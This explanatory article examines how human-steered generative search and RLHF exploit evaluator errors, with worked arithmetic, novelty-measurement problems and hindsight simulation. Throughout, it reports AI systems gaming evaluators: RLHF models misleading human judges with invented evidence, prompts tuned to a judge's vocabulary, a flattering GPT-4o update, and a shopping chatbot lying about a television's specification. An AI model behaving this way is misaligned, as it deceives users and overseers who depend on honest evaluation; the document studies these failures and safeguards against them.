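# Safeguards against evaluator exploitation in human-steered generative search

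## How human-steered generative search comes to exploit its evaluators

In human-steered generative search, a program produces many candidates, such as pictures, texts, designs or research ideas, and people choose which ones it develops further. The method suits problems where people can recognize a good result but cannot specify one in advance. Computer scientists have used it since the 1980s, mostly under the name of interactive evolution. In some newer systems, a model trained on human choices, or a language model with written instructions, does some or all of the choosing. The evaluator is the person or model that makes these choices.

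The method is vulnerable because the search receives only the evaluator's rating or choice, not a measure of the candidate's quality. A candidate that merely looks good to a hurried person does as well as one that is good, and over many rounds the misleading candidates can come to outnumber the good ones. Researchers have proposed several safeguards: letting people judge candidates after seeing the consequences, hiding superficial features, requiring diversity, supplying critiques, rotating evaluators, and keeping the results of some expert checks out of the search. Any of these might also reject candidates that look wrong only because they are new.

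### The loop

The best-documented example is Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007 and let visitors breed pictures. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour, and running it over every pixel draws the picture. A session starts with 15 pictures. The user picks between one and 14 of them, and the program mates and mutates the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding a function or connection, and shows 15 more. The user never has to state a goal or give a numerical score. A user who is happy with a picture publishes it, and anyone else can then "branch" it, which means breeding from that picture instead of from a random start.

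By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published pictures, the result of more than 155,000 selections. A published picture took a median of 11 generations in its own session (the mean was about 20), but had on average 151 generations of ancestry, spread over roughly ten earlier sessions. Users bred faces, animals, insects and landscapes. Their choices steered the search, since nothing recognisable appeared when Secretan and colleagues let the program pick parents at random for a similar number of generations. Most of the top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group, so a search that kept only the current favourites would have lost many of its later successes.

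In *Limbomorphs*, Alvarez and Levin (2026) describe Gifbreeder, a current descendant of Picbreeder that they built as an art tool for breeding three-second animations. It works much as Picbreeder does, except that its network takes time as an additional input. After several runs, they noticed patterns that seemed alive and bred families of them by branching from the first finds. Some of these "limbomorphs" appear to dodge obstacles that a user draws on the screen. Yet each animation is a single formula over space and time, with no separate creature in it, and Alvarez and Levin leave open whether the reactions reflect goal-directed behaviour or only appear to. Because people selected patterns for looking alive, the search produced more patterns with that appearance. That may be enough for art, but a biologist looking for simple organisms would also need to know whether the behaviour is goal-directed,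 which users' selections don't establish.

Other systems change who steers the search or how they steer it. In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025) let the user state explicit constraints, such as the share of the image that should be dark, but they used a fixed constraint in place of the user when they compared search methods. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces Picbreeder's users with vision-language models.

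### Fatigue and quick cues

Human attention limits the size and length of a human-steered search. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which scores its candidates by formula, usually runs a large population for hundreds of generations. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues point out in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* that nobody can expect this of a person, who gets tired or bored or stops caring. This problem is called user fatigue. Secretan and colleagues cite a survey that put the normal length of a single-user session at 10 to 20 generations.

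Picbreeder used branching to spread the work over many people. Quiroz and colleagues instead showed the user a few candidates from a population of 100, asked for the best (or the best and the worst), and estimated the quality of the rest from their similarity to those picks. This cut the number of user evaluations about tenfold. However, the "user" was a simulation that preferred strings with more ones, so the result doesn't show how people would choose when tired.

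Both remedies reduce each person's work, but neither makes people look more carefully at each candidate. Spending half a minute on each picture in 20 generations of 15 would take two and a half hours, which is a lot to ask of a website visitor, so evaluators rely on cues they can take in at a glance. This is often sensible. A long, well-organised answer does tend to come from someone who knows the subject, and noticing its length takes a second, while checking it might take ten minutes. But a cue is useful only while it goes along with quality, and a search that breeds from whatever carries the cue can produce the cue without the quality. A surface feature is a property that affects ratings without bearing on the quality in question. Length and formatting are the usual examples in text, and a pretty face in a picture can work the same way.

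How much fatigue itself adds is less certain. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and the longest runs clustered in the batches where agreement between the annotators fell fastest. They seem to have begun labelling with less attention, but there were only three of them, the trend was weak in one, and they were not steering a search. In *Survival of the Beautiful*, Machado (2017) observes, from experience rather than measurement, that users of evolutionary art systems see only a small local part of what is possible and come to value novelty over quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, cautions that some voters may go by length, tone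 or formatting without reading both answers properly, but it does not measure this either.

### What counts as exploitation

Call what the evaluator would endorse with full information and enough time the target quality, Q. The rating or choice that the search actually receives is the proxy score, S. The difference between them is the evaluator's error, E, so that

S = Q + E.

Exploitation is a rise in the proxy score that comes from E rather than Q, whether or not it was intended. If the winners of round 50 score three points higher than those of round 1 but are only one point better on careful judgment, one point of the gain is real improvement and two are exploitation. Most gains in practice are probably a mixture of the two, so a rising score is weak evidence of how much Q has improved.

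Selection can exploit an evaluator's errors only if they differ between candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case of an error that can't be exploited, in which someone rates everything exactly two points too high. The ranking is still perfect, so choosing by rating is as good as choosing by quality.

Random rating errors, such as a tired user clicking the wrong thumbnail, raise some candidates' scores and lower others, with no overall rise. Picking the top scorer introduces an upward bias, because that candidate is likely to have had a lucky rating, but rating it again removes the luck, and its offspring don't inherit it. Errors tied to a feature of the candidate recur when it is rated again and when its offspring share the feature. If people overrate symmetrical pictures, for example, they will overrate the same picture tomorrow and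 its symmetrical offspring too. This kind of error can build up over generations, and averaging more ratings from similar people won't remove it.

A search can exploit its evaluator without any deception. Machado describes programs that bred pictures for a neural network trained to recognise faces. They often converged on pictures that the network classified as faces but that look nothing like faces to humans. The mutation step contained no information about faces and was not designed to fool the network. Wahi notes that keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate a search on its evaluator's mistakes. Wahi also reports that, in a working system, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

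### If people simply like it

Suppose a Picbreeder user breeds a butterfly, likes it and publishes it. In what sense could the search have exploited that liking?

There is a decent argument that the search could not have exploited the user. A picture made to please is good if it pleases, so the user's liking is not an estimate of some further property and cannot be mistaken in the way a guess about a program's correctness can be. Q and S are then the same thing, E is zero for every picture, and every rise in liking is a real improvement. Picbreeder's goal of accumulating images that interest at least one user is close to this view. Quiroz and colleagues similarly hold that in subjective problems the user's input defines what counts as high or low, and that no optimum exists apart from it. The argument seems right at least that a critic with better taste has no authority to overrule the user.

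But it treats a person's liking for a picture as fixed. People can like a picture at a glance and tire of it by evening, or lose interest when they learn that it is a near copy of forty others on the site. On the considered-judgment view, target quality is the verdict the same person would give after a proper look, knowing what they would want to know, so it requires no outside standard. Exploiting someone's taste then means raising their first-glance liking while their considered liking stays the same. One can test for this by showing them the picture again a week later, at full size and beside its ancestors, and asking again.

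There is good reason to think that people's quick preferences differ from their considered ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. In an existing dataset of human ratings, dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant, who had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate,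 although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Wu's result is a problem for both sides, though. If people sincerely defend choices they never made, asking them to reflect may just produce better-sounding reasons for whatever is in front of them. Wu also cites earlier work with faces in which the false choice carried over into people's later choices. So "considered" has to mean more than "explained at length". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest some tests: a real preference should hold over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. If someone's verdict on a picture keeps changing with the order and the wording, there may be no target quality for that picture and that person, in which case asking whether the search exploited it makes no sense.

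The hard case is also narrower than it looks, because a click on "like" often serves as evidence for another claim, such as that a cover will sell the book or that an idea is new. The truth of these claims doesn't depend on whether the evaluator likes the output, so the evaluator can be plainly wrong about them.

### What selection does to error

Choosing the best-looking candidate produces exploitation on its own, as some arithmetic shows. Let Q and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The search generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest S.

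Since S is the sum of the two, its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.74 for N = 15 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. Multiplying by √2 gives the winner's expected score, 2.46 for N = 15 and 4.58 for N = 1,000. Q and E enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score. The score therefore exceeds the winner's quality by an average of about 1.23 when N = 15 (one Picbreeder screen) and about 2.29 when N = 1,000.

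The other half is real. Quality also rises by 1.23 and then by 2.29, so in this case a bigger search is worth having even though its scores become less trustworthy. The split depends on how much the candidates vary in each respect. Error supplies a share of the winner's score equal to

variance of E / (variance of Q + variance of E).

If evaluators make larger errors, so that the variance of E is 4, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 7.25 on average, of which 5.80 is error and only 1.45 is quality. If the candidates hardly differ in quality, nearly all of the gain in score is error.

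The good news about quality depends on the error being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. Suppose instead that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, errors above 10 might occur a quarter as often as errors above 5. A candidate that scores 10 might then have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or an ordinary quality and an error of 10. An error of 10 is around four to eight times less likely than an error of 5. Quality is still normally distributed, so a quality of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than one near the average. Almost every candidate with a very high score is therefore an ordinary one that the evaluator has badly misjudged. As N grows, the winner is the candidate with the largest error, so its expected quality falls back towards the average of the pool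 even as its score keeps rising.

Even a single loophole can make a larger search worse than a smaller one. For example, an evaluator might judge quality perfectly, except that one candidate in a thousand has a trick that adds 10 points to its score. With 15 candidates, the trick is almost always absent, and the winner's expected quality is 1.71. With 1,000 candidates, at least one has the trick 63% of the time, and a candidate with the trick then wins, so the winner's expected quality drops to about 1.37.

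Wu ran an experiment of this kind with models in every role. Wu deliberately swapped some of the labels in the training data for preference models, which learn from human choices to predict what people will prefer. These models then picked the best of up to 64 chatbot answers, and another preference model, trained on the unswapped labels, scored their picks. When half the labels were swapped, choosing from more answers steadily raised the corrupted model's scores but not those of the model trained on unswapped labels.

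Repeated selection can exploit evaluators more than a single round can. Choosing among finished candidates can only return something the generator was already producing, so it is unlikely to find a very rare trick unless N, the number of candidates, is large. Breeding starts each round from the previous winners. The average Picbreeder picture comes from 151 generations of 15 pictures each, or about 2,300 pictures along its line of descent, and any error people make in judging an inherited feature can affect selection again in each generation. Branching solved the fatigue problem, but it also gave the search many more opportunities to produce pictures that people misjudge.

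### An early demonstration with people

Most evidence of exploitation comes from models that stand in for people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that tested the effect on real human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common practice of training a language model to score well with a preference model. It changes the generator itself instead of choosing among its outputs, but both methods create the same opportunity to exploit the evaluator.

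Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers so they could measure Q separately from S. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a benchmark's set (34 on average). The human judges were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 students who knew Python. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, earned more for correct judgments, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

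Wen and colleagues used automated feedback during training instead of human feedback. For the questions, it came from two preference models, one built for this task and one built from general votes on chatbot answers. For the programs, they first observed that their human judges wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, a reasonable approximation of a quick human check.

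Training made people approve the outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and 14.3 on the programs, while correctness barely moved. The judges also got worse at judging:

| Training reward | Judges' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific preference model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
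| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two answers to choose from. The judges used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the judges relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model directly on correctness, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less.

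### What later work has added

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the original study. They checked the study's code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that, in roughly 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The preference models never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues fixed this for the general preference model, using a newer language model that could fit the whole text. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no gain. They did not repeat the human judging or the task-specific run. The rise from 42.9% to 58.5% comes from that task-specific run, which had the same defects.

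In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long inputs is common practice, and that they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect on the programming task, where around a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

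The critics seem to be right that the result is atypical. People did approve more wrong answers after training, and that finding still stands. But the model had almost no way to answer correctly, so its candidates hardly differed in quality in any way that the preference model could detect. In that situation, nearly all of the gain has to come from error. The study shows what happens when a generator can't find good candidates and an evaluator can't check them, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in other conditions.

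Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already misled people in deployed products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Gains against a simulated audience carried over to people in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which reports that people preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). However, a preference count measures S and can't show how much of the gain was Q.

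There is less evidence from people about pictures. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a review of work on tuning image generators, finds that human evaluations in this field often consist of one-time ratings of finished images and give less attention to how people revise what they want as they go. Seeing error build up in a loop like Picbreeder's would require asking the people who bred a line of pictures to judge it again at several points, with more time.

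## Real novelty, judged novelty and how to measure what a safeguard costs

A filter that rejected every unfamiliar candidate would prevent much exploitation, but it would also stop the search from finding anything new. Here, flattening means that a safeguard removes really novel candidates along with exploitative ones. Flattening is hard to measure because people use "novelty" for at least four properties, and a candidate can have one without the others.

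### Four meanings of novelty

A candidate may differ from what the search has already produced, or from what people have made before. It may seem new to the evaluator, which is judged novelty. Or it may be both new and worth having. Real novelty, as the term is used here, means difference from earlier work that survives a search of that work, together with value that holds up on inspection or in use. Three invented examples are enough to separate every pair of these properties:

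| Candidate | Unlike the search's earlier outputs | Unlike human work | Seems new to the evaluator | New and valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of random static | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A reworded copy of an obscure paper | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A small fix to a machine that the search invented | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A screen of static differs pixel by pixel from every other picture, but it looks much like any other screen of static. Something similar happens in text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work on sampling temperature, a setting that makes a language model choose improbable words more often when it is set higher. In that work, temperature was only weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly to incoherence.

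Reworded copies are a real hazard with generated research proposals, because an evaluator who has never seen the original can't recognise them. A rule that rewards distance from earlier outputs can also reject a design that is new. Suppose a search produces forty versions of a gearbox that jam, then moves one tooth and produces one that works. The working gearbox looks like the forty failures, so the rule would reject it.

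An evaluator can also recognize that an idea is new and rate it lower for that reason. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, a proposal to treat them with antibiotics would have struck many reviewers as new and probably as wrong, even though it was sound.

Software that measures the distance between texts can also misjudge novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 published computer science papers. It then gave six language models the earlier papers that had influenced each published paper and asked for new questions. Two embedding models, which place similar texts close together, put the generated questions farther from the earlier papers than the reconstructed questions, so the generated questions would count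 as more novel by distance alone. But experts who read a sample called many of the generated questions narrow and too tied to the earlier papers.

### Evaluators flatten without any safeguard

Evaluators can underrate candidates as well as overrate them. If people overrate what is familiar, an unfamiliar candidate of equal quality scores lower, and selection removes it before anyone evaluates it again.

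Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found this pattern in the human choices that developers use to train language models. Annotators systematically favoured familiar text, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. A language model's probabilities served as the measure of familiarity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that the preference remained when the answers were equally correct, so it can't be explained only by familiar answers being right more often.

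Even a mild bias of this kind can remove most of the variety. RLHF usually also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Let p(y) be the starting probability of an answer y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best the model can do is to give y a new probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Now suppose that the reward consists of the answer's quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log p(y). The new probability is then proportional to

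p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β).

Suppose a model starts out giving two equally good answers 80% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1 and the rarer answer's share drops from 20% to about 6%. A second round with the same bias would reduce it to 0.4%.

Experts also seem to mark down highly novel research proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned, anonymous proposals out of 150. A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and its novelty was the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research. Among the 689 evaluations with enough background data, a straight-line fit put the most novel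 proposals about 2.7 points below the least novel on a ten-point scale. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal but could not randomise its novelty, so they can't rule out that the reviewers were right and the most novel proposals did have poorer prospects. A pair of keywords that nobody has combined before may be a breakthrough, or it may be a combination that nobody had reason to try.

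Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, compared citations to papers from 170,000 grants awarded by the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. Papers from a fully novel grant had an expected 76 citations, against 29 for a fully conventional one, at the National Science Foundation, and 56 against 40 at the National Institutes of Health. This suggests that marking novelty down loses influential work, but every grant in the data had already passed review. If reviewers are harder on novel proposals, the ones they accept are probably unusually good, so their citations are a poor guide to how the rejected ones would have done.

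### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Preference models for images show a cruder form of flattening. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue against tuning image generators to one universal standard of beauty. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to ask for things that rating guidelines usually count as faults, such as bad lighting, blur or an oppressive mood. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. A large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed well with those of human raters, decided which of the two better matched the rewritten caption.

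Several preference models were then tested on the same choice. HPSv3 chose correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for an earlier version, HPSv2.1, and 85% for PickScore. BLIP, which matches images to text and has had no preference training, reached 97%, so the captions were not too hard for a small model to match to images.

The same thing happened with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them angry, fearful or sad, and asked for the negative emotion in the prompt. HPSv3 chose the angry picture 19% of the time, the fearful one 32% and the sad one 44%. The problem extends to real paintings. About 10,000 of them averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than most modern image generators average. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while a polished generated picture often scores 10 to 15.

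Part of the explanation may be how HPSv3's developers chose their data. They kept only pairs of pictures on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence, which removed the disagreements that would have revealed unusual tastes. Guo and colleagues did not give those annotators the same choices, and the annotators might well have accepted a blurry picture when the prompt asked for blur. A picture that is ugly because the prompt asked for it is also not necessarily novel. Still, a search that used HPSv3 in place of people would have trouble finding original art that isn't conventionally attractive.

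### Asking for novelty can also go wrong

Telling the evaluator to reward novelty is one remedy, but the search may then learn to produce whatever seems novel, true or not.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested this with hypotheses that a computer could check against two benchmarks. Each benchmark lists the measured performance of every design in a small space. NAS-Bench-201 covers small image-recognition networks, and HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of settings for a simpler network. A hypothesis might be that a certain change to a network helps more when another part has a certain setting. Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, only 198 are true.

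In the baseline, a language model proposed ten hypotheses in a single request. For comparison, Yang and Shi had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, revise the instructions and workflow around the generator over three rounds. Claude Opus also served as the judge, rating novelty and quality out of ten each, and the aim was to raise the total. They developed the procedure with another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet, on NAS-Bench-201, and then tried it unchanged on the other benchmark and with other generators, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The results come from 24 fresh runs in each condition:

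| Benchmark and generator | Judge's score, baseline | Judge's score, evolved procedure | True hypotheses, baseline | True hypotheses, evolved procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Claude Sonnet | Not rated | Not rated | 79% | 43% |
| NAS-Bench-201, Claude Opus | 8.25 | 8.88 | 87% | 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 8.04 | 8.63 | 69% | 26% |
| HPOBench, Claude Sonnet | 8.12 | 9.17 | 82% | 43% |
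| HPOBench, Claude Opus | 8.17 | 9.96 | 90% | 42% |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 | 8.63 | 89% | 35% |

The score rose wherever the judge rated both conditions, while the share of true hypotheses fell by between 46% and 68%.

Base rates explain part of the fall. The evolved instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious". Claims are often obvious because they are true, and these two types were true most often. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of all possible claims about replacing one particular operation with another are true, compared with 6.7% of those outside the obvious types. Claude Sonnet drew 3% of its hypotheses from outside the obvious types before the change and 74% after it.

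But base rates can't explain all of it. When Yang and Shi compared claims of the same type on HPOBench, the evolved procedure's claims were true 35–43% of the time, compared with 80–96% for the baseline's, so the hypotheses had become worse as well as less obvious.

Yang and Shi also had GPT-6 Astra judge the same hypotheses. In all six comparisons, it rated the evolved procedure's output higher for novelty and lower for quality, and the total rose by at most a third of a point. The lower quality ratings showed that something was wrong, but adding them to the novelty ratings nearly hid this. Keeping the two scores separate would have been an easy precaution.

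Both judges were models, not people, and the ground truth came from the benchmark tables. The result also concerns a single procedure from one run of the optimiser, and claims about network settings are much narrower than most research ideas. The result shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

The same study offers some evidence that surprise and truth don't have to trade off against each other. In another procedure, Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and was told to keep the ten it believed but expected other models to doubt. On NAS-Bench-201, this produced more true claims than a panel of models had predicted, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. The gain depends on a few recurring claims and one generator, so it may not generalize.

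### How far to trust a novelty score

Models' judgments of novelty also shift with the wording of the prompt. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) paired highly rated conference submissions that reviewers had praised as original with ideas that an older language model generated without any literature. It asked six models which idea in each pair was more novel, and varied the wording. One prompt mentioned that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing the mention of reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and cut its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%.

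Access to related papers helped some judges by up to 16 points and misled others. One judge had agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After seeing papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts.

Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the generated ideas were less novel. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing their source agreed every time, including on 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. The instability doesn't depend on this assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

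Human experts and model judges can also disagree about the direction of the difference. For 50 of their cases, Sinhahajari and colleagues asked two experts whether the published authors' question or GPT-5.5's best of five was less obvious, without revealing which was which. The experts chose the authors' question 78% and 56% of the time, while two model judges chose it 8% and 18% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the cases, so their verdicts are not a definitive standard, but both leaned the opposite way from the models. A higher novelty rating from a model judge alone is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard has preserved real novelty.

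### Two questions for every safeguard

To test whether a safeguard shrinks the gap between proxy score and target quality, researchers can run the search with and without it, using the same generator and the same number of candidates and rounds. People then judge the winners carefully, on the same scale as the proxy score, and the search does not use their judgments.

In the earlier example, the winners gained three points in score but only one in quality. A safeguard that leaves gains of 2 in score and 1.5 in quality has cut the gap from two points to half a point and also found better candidates. One that leaves gains of 0.5 and 0.4 has cut the gap to 0.1, but mostly by stopping the search from making progress. Results therefore have to include the quality gain as well as the gap.

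*Does the safeguard preserve coverage, and the quality of the best candidates as well as the average?* Coverage is how much of a chosen space of differences the archive spans. The archive is the stored set of candidates from which the search continues. More coverage isn't automatically better, since random static would score well on many measures of it.

Skobelev and colleagues suggest comparing a model's variety with that of people. They calculate how likely two independent model answers to the same prompt are to coincide, or how similar they are on average, and divide this by the same figure for human answers. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On survey questions, three of four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and training on enough human answers brought all four close to 1. On programming tasks, some models began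 with more variety than people. A loss of variety is therefore not inherent to language models, and designers can't use that to excuse a safeguard that causes one. Human variety is a sensible target for imitating survey answers, but too modest for a search meant to find something nobody has made.

A safeguard can raise the average quality of candidates while removing the best ones. For example, suppose 90 of 100 candidates are ordinary and have a quality of 5. Of the ten odd ones, nine are failures with a quality of 1 and one is excellent, with a quality of 10. The average is 4.69. A safeguard that removes all ten odd candidates raises the average to 5 but lowers the quality of the best candidate from 10 to 5.

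Real inventions may be distributed in a similar way. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) cites a study of patents in which novel combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. If so, cautious reviewers could be right to reject most novel proposals and still miss the most important ones.

To detect this kind of loss, someone has to judge a sample of the candidates a safeguard rejects as well as those that survive it. They should preferably judge the rejected ones more than once, because highly novel work often goes unrecognised at first, as Ke and colleagues point out.

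## Rating after simulated consequences

In consequence-based evaluation, people rate a candidate after learning what happens when it is used, rather than on first sight. In the simplest version, the evaluator waits an hour or a week before rating but receives no new information. In another, a program predicts what would happen if somebody used the candidate, and the evaluator sees that prediction before rating. In a third, somebody actually uses the candidate, and the evaluator rates it after seeing the results.

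A pause helps people who misjudged a candidate through haste, but not people who lack a fact. A customer who believes a false claim about a television will probably still believe it tomorrow. Real outcomes can supply the missing fact, but they take time to appear. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out that studies which follow people over time are hard to scale, and that their results are hard to trace to any one behaviour of a model because so much else affects people's lives. A search that needs a verdict every round can't wait for such results, so simulated outcomes are used to try to get some of the same benefit quickly.

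### The argument for simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It works like RLHF, except that the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The argument for it has five steps:

1. The value of an output often lies in what happens after someone acts on it.
2. Anyone who rates the output immediately has to predict what will happen.
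3. The output can influence that prediction, so training for high ratings rewards outputs that make people too optimistic.
4. If a simulator works out what happens without using the output as evidence about the world, the output can't distort the result in this way.
5. Misleading people therefore earns less, and helping them choose well earns more.

An earlier workshop abstract of *RLHS* attributes the gain to "simply delaying human feedback", but by this argument a delay helps only if outcomes appear during it.

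Liang and colleagues define two quantities to make this precise. Let z stand for what a person believes and intends after reading the output, and s for the actual state of the world, such as which televisions have which features. EU(s, z) is the utility that the person can expect from acting on z when the world is in state s. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

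hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w).

Here b(s | z) is the person's belief about the world, and P(s | w) is the simulator's estimate, based on its information w. Foresight value is how well the person expects things to go, and hindsight value is how well they can be expected to go under the simulator's estimate, given what the person will do.

The output affects z, which enters the foresight value twice, by determining both what the person does and the kind of world they imagine doing it in. In the hindsight value, z determines only what the person does, so a false claim can still persuade someone to buy the wrong television but can't make the purchase turn out well.

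### Shopping for a television

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a shopping chatbot. The customer has one firm requirement and wants to pay as little as possible. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that fails the requirement has a utility of −1. Otherwise the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one example, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. Televisions A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. B costs $1,010, but its resolution is not specified. Buying C is worth 1,438/1,438 = 1, while buying A is worth 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. If an unspecified resolution counts as failing the requirement, buying B is worth −1. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the simulated customer bought it. The chatbot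 trained with hindsight recommended C.

The temptation to lie is clearest when nothing on offer is suitable. An honest chatbot then leads the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0 in both foresight and hindsight. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that one television has 8K resolution, and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true. If it were true, that television would be the only suitable one, and buying it would be worth 1 rather than −1. The foresight value of the lie is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is higher than the value of honesty. With an accurate simulator, the lie's hindsight value is −1.

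Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing further ahead makes comparisons more accurate. Suppose that the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The unseen remainder can then shift the comparison of two outputs by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0, about 1.1 when N = 20 and about 0.05 when N = 50. However, the proof covers only the part of the outcome that the evaluator doesn't see, so it gives no protection if the part they do see is wrong.

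### What the experiments found

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see all the features.

Models supplied all the training feedback. The chatbots were two small Meta language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and picked which of two shops had served it better. Under "partial hindsight", the evaluator received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. Under "oracle hindsight", it received all the outcome information.

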